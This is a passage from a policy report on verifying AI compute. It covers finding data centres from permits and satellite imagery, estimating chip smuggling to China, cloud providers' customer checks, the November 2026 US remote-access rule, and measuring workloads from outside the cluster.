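The clusters that are hardest to detect are also the slowest. This helps an authority that only wants to find large training runs, but it helps much less with inference. By the rough estimate given earlier, 1,000 H100s could have generated all the tokens for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours.

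### Permits and power lines

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of how to find and measure AI data centres. Epoch's researchers often start from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, and then look for official documents.

Air-quality permits are especially useful. Large data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because these pollute, the company has to tell the local government how many it will install and how powerful they are. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest sites increasingly install less. An application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. But the company may later change its plans, and many local governments don't put their permits online.

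Grid connections provide similar evidence. In 2024 the American grid operator MISO reported that many of its announced new loads were large data centres. An authority that could demand utilities' records could look for big customers missing from its list of declared sites. But high consumption does not prove that a site holds AI chips, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. A state could also keep a site out of utilities' records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

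### Measuring a site from above

Satellite images can show whether a company has carried out its plans. To distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

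The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers identify the type of cooler, count the units and measure the fans. They then calculate:

power of the computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. A count at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, giving an estimated total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW of cooling.

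The method fails badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Analysts also need to know whether a finished building is in use. Thermal images from drones can help, but someone has to fly the drone near the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on smaller clues in satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it. By May, images showed coloured smears caused by moving blades on some of the fans, and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating.

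Even an accurate power figure leaves the number and type of chips uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei campus has 170 MW of computing equipment and the capacity of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. For SpaceX's Colossus 2, which uses more efficient chips, its estimate is 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kW each. If an authority found 140 MW of computing equipment without knowing the chip type, the site could have between 67,000 and 165,000 H100-equivalents.

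### How much outsiders have found

Public mapping of AI data centres has expanded quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 American sites in November 2025. Thirteen months later, the database covers 96 sites in several countries, with a total of 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

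Epoch AI expects its power estimate for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to check whether an operator has declared roughly the right amount of equipment, but an operator could still leave out a quarter of it without creating an obvious discrepancy.

This record is weak evidence of how well the method would work against someone trying to hide. Many of the companies in the database publicised their sites, and several disclosed their power capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute. It also often cannot tell who is using a site.

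### What intelligence agencies can add

States have better cameras than the public, and they can intercept communications, break into computers and recruit informants. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody has published a test of this.

An agency might learn of a secret data centre from the people it needs, who include electricians, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues therefore count national intelligence as one of their six layers of verification. A state can use it without the other side's cooperation, but they consider its effectiveness unclear, and other countries may find its results hard to verify. A government that accused a rival of hiding a cluster might have to choose between revealing its source and asking other countries to trust it.

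Intelligence is also less useful for learning what happens inside a data centre than for finding it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that satellites and spies can show a state's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably reveal what its computers are doing.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on chips instead of buildings. Most data centres hold no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would readily open to foreigners. The chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so counting them as they are made is easier than searching for them later.

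Chip designers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell know what they sold and to whom. An authority can compare these sales with the clusters that buyers have declared. But sales records list only the first buyer, who may resell the chips or move them.

Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites can reveal a gap without explaining it, as happened with Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's investigation, as quoted by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's own inspections of its sites catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, which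 is a reason to ask where the chips are but does not establish their location.

A chip registry would keep the record up to date after the sale. Under the MIRI draft, each country would list the type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, with 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners couldn't report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

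Inspectors could check a registry by sampling. Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer, registers 50,000 chips and secretly moves 500 of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works only if Tarn cannot put a false serial number on another chip. Location checks built into chips might eventually help with that problem. Sampling also cannot find chips that Tarn never registered.

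### How many chips have been smuggled

US export controls are the best available test of chip tracking, because the government has tried since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI compute. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures exclude machines abroad that Chinese customers rent.

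Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The median result was about 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, which gave about 700,000.

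The two results are close, but they rely on some of the same press reports. The first also depends heavily on the assumed share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, and the estimate is eight times higher at the bottom of that range than at the top. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud partly guided Epoch AI's choice, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often.

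Earlier estimates are of a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. As part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these figures were probably unreliable. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 chips for 2024, but it used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement between the two estimates is only modest support.

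Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on dealers or journalists. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, although customs agencies also classify goods differently.

Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs officers found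 72 servers containing AI chips at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, described in the paperwork as computer parts.

### Two prosecutions

In the largest American case, the Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The department would have to prove these allegations in court.

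Before shipping chips, a supplier could easily check whether the buyer has somewhere to run them. In the indictment, prosecutors wrote that the front company "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. Epoch AI puts the number of chips at about 80,000. At 1.4 kW each, they would need 112 MW, so a genuine buyer would have had a large data centre, or contracts for space and power in several, which the supplier could have asked to see. The Commerce Department did put a hold on shipments to the company, but the public learned of the allegations only much later, from the indictment.

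The case against a company called Hao Global produced firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. According to the plea deal that ended the case, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Running all of them would take only 2.5 MW, so an analyst would have had little hope of finding them in overhead imagery.

### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also avoid building a large site by training one model at several small ones. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of the data and works out how to adjust the model's parameters. The groups then combine their adjustments before starting the next step. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments is a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, but 22 hours over a typical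 home connection of 100 megabits per second.

Newer methods reduce this traffic by letting each site run many training steps before combining its results with the others'. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold, and warns that within a decade outsiders may no longer be able to detect frontier training runs by physical means.

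How soon distributed training matters depends on who is doing it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several clusters from training on machines that volunteers contribute. Google has already trained frontier models, Gemini 1 and 1.5, across multiple data centres with fast links between them. Volunteer training is far behind. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but a model of that size would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) investigates training a 405-billion-parameter model over home-grade internet, with at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site.

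Scher and Thiergart worry about a case between these extremes, in which a state splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 7 MW, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size. If the split made training take 30% longer, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 38 days instead of 29. That delay would hardly deter a government willing to break a treaty.

However, each extra site gives an authority another chance of detecting the operation, because it needs staff, power and a network connection. If an authority had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 2% per site, that chance would fall to 33%. Twenty small sites also need as many chips in total as one large site, so sales records and export controls remain useful, as Kryś and colleagues emphasise.

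### Gathering chips into declared sites

The MIRI draft would close most small sites so that there are fewer to police. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters would send their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

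Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that many would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. But 20 such groups working together with no loss of efficiency could do it in 37 days, so the draft also forbids owners from networking small groups or rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring.

Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so the first stage would be quick. The draft expects governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth day. The last stage looks much less realistic. The draft acknowledges that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and its timetable has governments registering the smallest ones only in the second year, long after the treaty's deadline.

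The proposal would have serious drawbacks. Governments would have to build space for the relocated chips and might have to compensate the chips' owners, which the US Constitution could require. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. The United States would give up its lead in AI, everyone would lose the benefits of more capable models, and officials would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous. A reader who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do could reasonably reject the proposal.

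A government could also expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it had gathered. Destroying the chips would prevent this, but the proposal keeps them in use so that people can go on running existing models. It relies on other countries to notice and respond, if necessary by disabling the sites. Governments may dislike gathering their chips in a few known places because that makes them easier to disable.

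Better algorithms would also make the limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years to keep the same level out of reach. They therefore propose restricting AI research too, but concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

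They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with voluntary disclosures about data centres. If governments did adopt it, smuggled chips would be an immediate problem. Even if China located 99% of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 6,600, working together, could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

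## Using cloud providers to identify customers and large workloads

A developer that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. The Chinese technology company iFlytek, for example, rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. A cloud provider would have an account for such a customer and a bill for every hour of use. Customs records would not reveal the rental, because no chip crosses a border, and a satellite image of the data centre would not show who was using the chips.

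*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud providers legal duties because of what they know about their customers. Governments already give such duties to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which keep records of payments and report certain transactions. Far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, and each typically serves several developers, so an authority could learn about many customers from a few providers.

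### What a provider already holds

To find out what providers record, Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and read the privacy policies of others, both large and small.

| Data | What it helps to establish | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Number of chips rented and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
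| Power use and traffic between machines | The type and amount of work | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, more precisely | Some do | To some extent, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and model settings | Which model the customer ran and how it made it | No, and most cannot inspect them | |

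The records are therefore better evidence of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer is. A provider could accurately bill a customer for a year's use of 10,000 chips without knowing who ultimately controlled the account.

### Four roles

Heim and colleagues would give providers four roles, the first of which is security. Providers already guard their buildings, update the software built into their machines and keep customers' work separate. If the customer also takes sensible precautions, these measures protect a model's weights against most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against state hackers.

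As record keepers, providers would retain basic data about large customers long enough to be useful. If a dangerous model appeared and nobody admitted to training it, investigators could look for customers who had rented enough chips to do so. Providers would not have to analyse the data, and in many cases would hand it over only under a warrant or another legal demand.

Verification takes more work because a provider would have to confirm who a customer was, ask what it intended to do, and check the answer against the machines' behaviour. Tarn, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, declared only inference on its 20,000 rented H100s. Its provider could look for signs of training on those machines and ask Tarn to explain any it found, much as a bank asks about an unusual payment.

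Finally, providers could enforce rules by cutting customers off, which they can already do to any account. They could also slow a customer's work, or refuse to start a very large job until the developer proved that it had notified the government. They could not yet block a specific model, because they normally cannot tell which model a customer is running.

### Measuring and classifying a workload

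Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate the size of a workload, and probably its type, without reading its content. A provider's billing records are enough for the hardware calculation described earlier, which gives an upper limit on the size. For a closer estimate, the provider can use counters on the chips that record the number of instructions run, or measure power use and the data moving in and out of memory.

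Classifying the workload relies on patterns in chip use and network traffic. In 2024 a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular bursts of traffic between machines and little communication with the internet. A service answering customers' questions would exchange data with the internet all day, and would probably be busier when its users were awake.

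The evidence for automatic classification is encouraging but comes from easier conditions than cloud providers would face. Classifiers trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 workloads could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers, using only power measurements, did about as well on different kinds of work. But Heim and colleagues warn that researchers had mostly run the workloads in these studies themselves, on few types of hardware. Distinguishing kinds of model is also a different task from distinguishing training from inference.

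Even a classifier that is 95% accurate could flag too many innocent workloads. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads a year, ten of which are training runs that it must report, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would flag nine or ten of the real cases along with about 500 innocent ones. Now suppose the provider first uses billing records to discard every workload too small to matter, leaving 100. The classifier would flag about 14 of these, two-thirds of them real, and staff could reasonably follow up that many by hand. Measuring size is therefore valuable, even though it doesn't show what a workload is for.

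Since 2024, changes in how developers train models have probably made workloads harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, the same chips alternate between generating attempts at a task, which resembles inference, and training on the results. When a developer spreads training over several data centres, each site's records cover only part of the run.

In the legal analysis *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) accepts that providers can report objective measures such as processing power and training time. An authority could use these measures to decide which developers to question, but it would still have to test their models.

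### The customer-identification proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run "know your customer" checks. The companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. According to Lu, the report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The government could also have ordered a provider to restrict a foreign account, but only where there was a demonstrated pattern of malicious online activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the government had no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from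 training a model that somebody might misuse later. The proposal did not cover American customers.

The proposal seems to have stalled, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described the rules as proposed and suggested that Commerce might update them before the year ended. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty. The proposal kept part of its legal basis because it also drew on an order from Trump's first term. Lu still called it a draft in autumn 2025.

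### Why renting was not an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a company in China use chips that required a licence for export to China.

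In its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, to limit where advanced chips went. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for the chips and controlled the export of some models' weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the most trusted companies could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries, and less than 7% in any single country not on the list.

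Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider risked helping a customer break the law if the customer trained a controlled model on the provider's machines and then sent the weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers in that position to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if needed.

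The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This gave Chinese companies a way to obtain chips through their operations abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would require licences for chips sent to any company headquartered in China, whatever the destination. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

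Meanwhile, officials and legislators began to address remote access directly. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips itself, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) lists the Senate version as S. 3519. Also in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the export of certain chips to China, with conditions. One condition requires the final recipient to screen its customers rigorously so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

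### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. It still controls the movement and use of chips instead of treating cloud service itself as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. Those customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS will consider applications case by case.

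Under the ultimate-parent test, a start-up in Singapore run by Singaporeans would count as a Chinese customer if the company at the top of its ownership chain had its headquarters in Shanghai. The rule applies whether the data centre provides the computing directly or indirectly, so it still covers customers who buy through a reseller. Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on any ownership or control by people in the listed places.

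A supplier cannot escape liability by avoiding awkward questions. US export regulations have long defined knowledge of a fact to include awareness that it is very likely true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. But a supplier that asked sensible questions and was told convincing lies might not have broken any rule.

A data centre may also take on Chinese customers years after it bought its chips. BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer, so the owner or operator may need a licence even if the original sale was lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the current holder had no part in that sale.

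Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat. A provider relying on this exemption would need to confirm that a customer's chips were recommending products and not training a chatbot. It might have to use the classification methods that Heim and colleagues describe.

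The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They would regularly show BIS where American companies were placing chips in those countries, but not who was renting them.

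BIS has now formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which was the reason for asking customers whether they plan to export a model. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means

BIS defines a significant volume of computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP. The threshold is therefore:

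12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could do the following amount of work in a year:

760 × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This amount of compute is just below the EU's threshold and about a tenth of California's. The chips would draw only about 1.1 MW, so the rule covers customers that an authority would struggle to find by looking for buildings.

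The threshold is also lower than a comparable one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception that would have let a buyer receive chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP each year, or about 1,700 H100s. However, that exception limited shipments, while the new threshold limits access.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with access to 800 H100s for one week exceeds it, though the chips could do only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, while a customer with 700 H100s for ten years stays below it, though they could do nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can check a limit on speed on the day it signs a contract, but to check a limit on total FLOP it would have to keep a running count.

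The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If two separate sites each gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s, each would provide 7.9 million TPP and fall below the limit, but if the sites were linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP would need a licence.

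### How identification fails

A determined customer can hide behind layers of companies or nominal owners. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the real owner. Providers could afford these checks for the few customers that rent thousands of chips. A mismatch in the provider's records might also raise suspicion, for example if a company that claimed to be Brazilian always logged in from another continent. None of this is conclusive, since many honest companies employ people abroad.

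Resellers make it harder to trace a workload to its owner, because a provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller may know only the reseller. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run their own identity checks. The new rule covers indirect access, but the provider may have to rely on what the reseller tells it. An authority could ask for the reseller's customer list and check whether the capacity the reseller sold matches the capacity it rented.

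If a customer rents from several providers, each may see only modest use. Suppose a company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. No single rental would exceed 12,000,000 TPP, but together the chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Training one model across all of them would be slow and awkward, but the company could easily use them for inference or separate experiments. Money launderers similarly split up a payment to stay below the amount that banks must report.

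If a developer splits its training between cloud providers, only someone who can combine the providers' records would see the total compute. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers keep records in a standard form. They want these records to include speed as well as total compute, because a developer could start training a model with one provider and finish with another to keep each total low, but it would still have rented an unusually powerful cluster from each.

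The 2024 proposal applied only to American providers and their resellers, so providers elsewhere were its largest problem. The new rule covers foreign data centres through their chips, but BIS still has to find out who their customers are. Stan notes that US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider mentioned earlier that had thousands of chips unaccounted for, of passing chips on. Such a provider might not report its customers reliably. Commerce has warned that it may impose import restrictions or stricter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to investigate. The rule does little about data centres whose chips fall outside American export controls.

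When a developer owns its machines, an authority has no separate provider to ask. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to the company's internal computing, so Google, for instance, would have to keep the same records on its own AI laboratory as on an outside customer. An authority could inspect those records, but they would come from the company under investigation. The method therefore works best for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing.

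Even a separate provider may be reluctant to report a valuable customer. Anthropic, for example, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. A provider with a contract that large has a strong reason to accept its customer's explanations, so the law would have to penalise providers for failing to report what their own records plainly showed.

### Objections from industry

Critics of the 2024 proposal, including a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, argued that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues accept that the requirement was broad and defend a narrower one that would cover only customers with enough computing power for frontier AI. There are few such customers, and providers already collect most of the necessary data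 about them.

This answers the concern about cost well, but not the one about competition. A customer that dislikes the checks can move to a country without them, and Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme would depend on many governments adopting it. The new American rule reduces the problem by also applying to chips abroad. But the AI Diffusion Rule applied worldwide too, and industry and allied governments protested against it.

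Companies have had little time to prepare for the November rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to raise in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. In the meantime, it suggests that providers consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about whether past remote access was legal could be challenged, which matters to data centres that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

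The government defends the rule as closing an obvious gap. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. If a Chinese company needs a licence to buy 1,000 H100s, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to use the same chips remotely without one. The procedural objection is stronger. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, rather than its own staff. The companies that would have to apply the definitions had no chance to test them first.

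### Privacy and encryption

Cloud customers often entrust providers with valuable secrets, and the large providers promise not to look at them. According to Lu, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption, and Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can keep the keys themselves. All three also offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data even while a machine is processing it. A law requiring providers to examine customers' models or data would force them to break these promises and might also be unconstitutional.

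The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally apply to private companies, but Lu argues that a court might treat a provider as the government's agent if it inspected customers' data only because the law required it to. The customer would then have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Lu thinks this may cover records of compute use but should not cover content that a customer has encrypted. A vague sentence in the provider's terms of service would not necessarily count as the customer's consent to a search.

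Providers could also bring a claim under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects courts to allow compulsory reports of routine facts, such as how many chips a customer used. Requiring providers to give subjective opinions about a customer's model would be more doubtful, and requiring them to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have treated code as expression. That last point seems less certain than Lu suggests, since a court could decide that such software is a tool rather than expression.

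The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to report training runs according to what the model might be capable of, but it did not explain how they would find that out. A cautious provider might have felt obliged to inspect the customer's data. The November 2026 rule mostly avoids this problem because it depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it has, which a provider can establish without decrypting anything.

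Monitoring only metadata, meaning records about a workload and not its content, therefore avoids the strongest constitutional objection, but some privacy concerns remain. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements of chips could expose something about a customer's data. The measurements could also help providers that compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic while developing its own models, and Anthropic would not want Google's researchers to know when it started a large training run or how efficiently it used its chips. A sensible law would let providers use these measurements only for billing, maintenance and compliance.

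Limiting the checks to very large customers also reduces conflict with privacy laws, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, and very few individuals rent hundreds of AI chips.

A provider that does not inspect customers' content cannot confirm which data trained a model, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it reported. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could one day use confidential computing to prove such facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial data centres.

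## Checking what ran on a cluster with outside measurements

A developer that owns its machines also controls their logs, so it could alter the logs before an inspection. Readings from the sensors built into its chips pass through its software, so it could alter those too. A verifier that trusts neither source can attach its own instruments to the cables and power lines, and can rerun some of the declared work on other computers.

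Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, declares that a cluster of 20,000 H100s spent 90 days training one model with 500 billion parameters. The authority knows where the cluster is but has only Tarn's word for what the cluster did. It could check Tarn's account against the data that moved through the network, the electricity the chips drew and the results of re-running parts of the job.

### Recording the traffic

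According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the adjustments that chips exchange during training stay on the data centre's internal network, where outsiders cannot observe them. A verifier therefore has to install network taps on site to copy the data passing through the cables.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed taps for the cables that link a data centre to the outside world. Their fingerprinting device would work in four steps:

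1. The device calculates a hash of each batch of data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string that changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.
2. It sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure computing facility.
4. The facility checks the data against the hashes, then re-runs the declared job to see whether it produces the same data.

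Tarn could not invent a record afterwards, because the invented data would not match the hashes. Tarn also needs to be sure that the device sends the verifier nothing else. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fibre, would give Tarn a copy of everything the verifier receives.

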